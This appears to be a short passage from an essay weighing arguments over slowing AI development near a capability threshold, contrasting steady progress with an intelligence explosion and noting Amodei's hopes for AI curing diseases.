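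Smith also considers only slowing the approach to the threshold. A waiting period would still limit how quickly each model could contribute to the next after a company crossed the threshold. This answers his argument only if regulators can still enforce the rule then and every leading developer obeys it.

Smith concedes that a slowdown might help if AI progresses steadily, without an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even then, so he sees less difference between steady progress and an explosion than most writers do. Since nobody knows which will happen, his concession is a good reason to slow down, which would at least give people a few more years if an explosion does come.

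Slowing down for those years would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.
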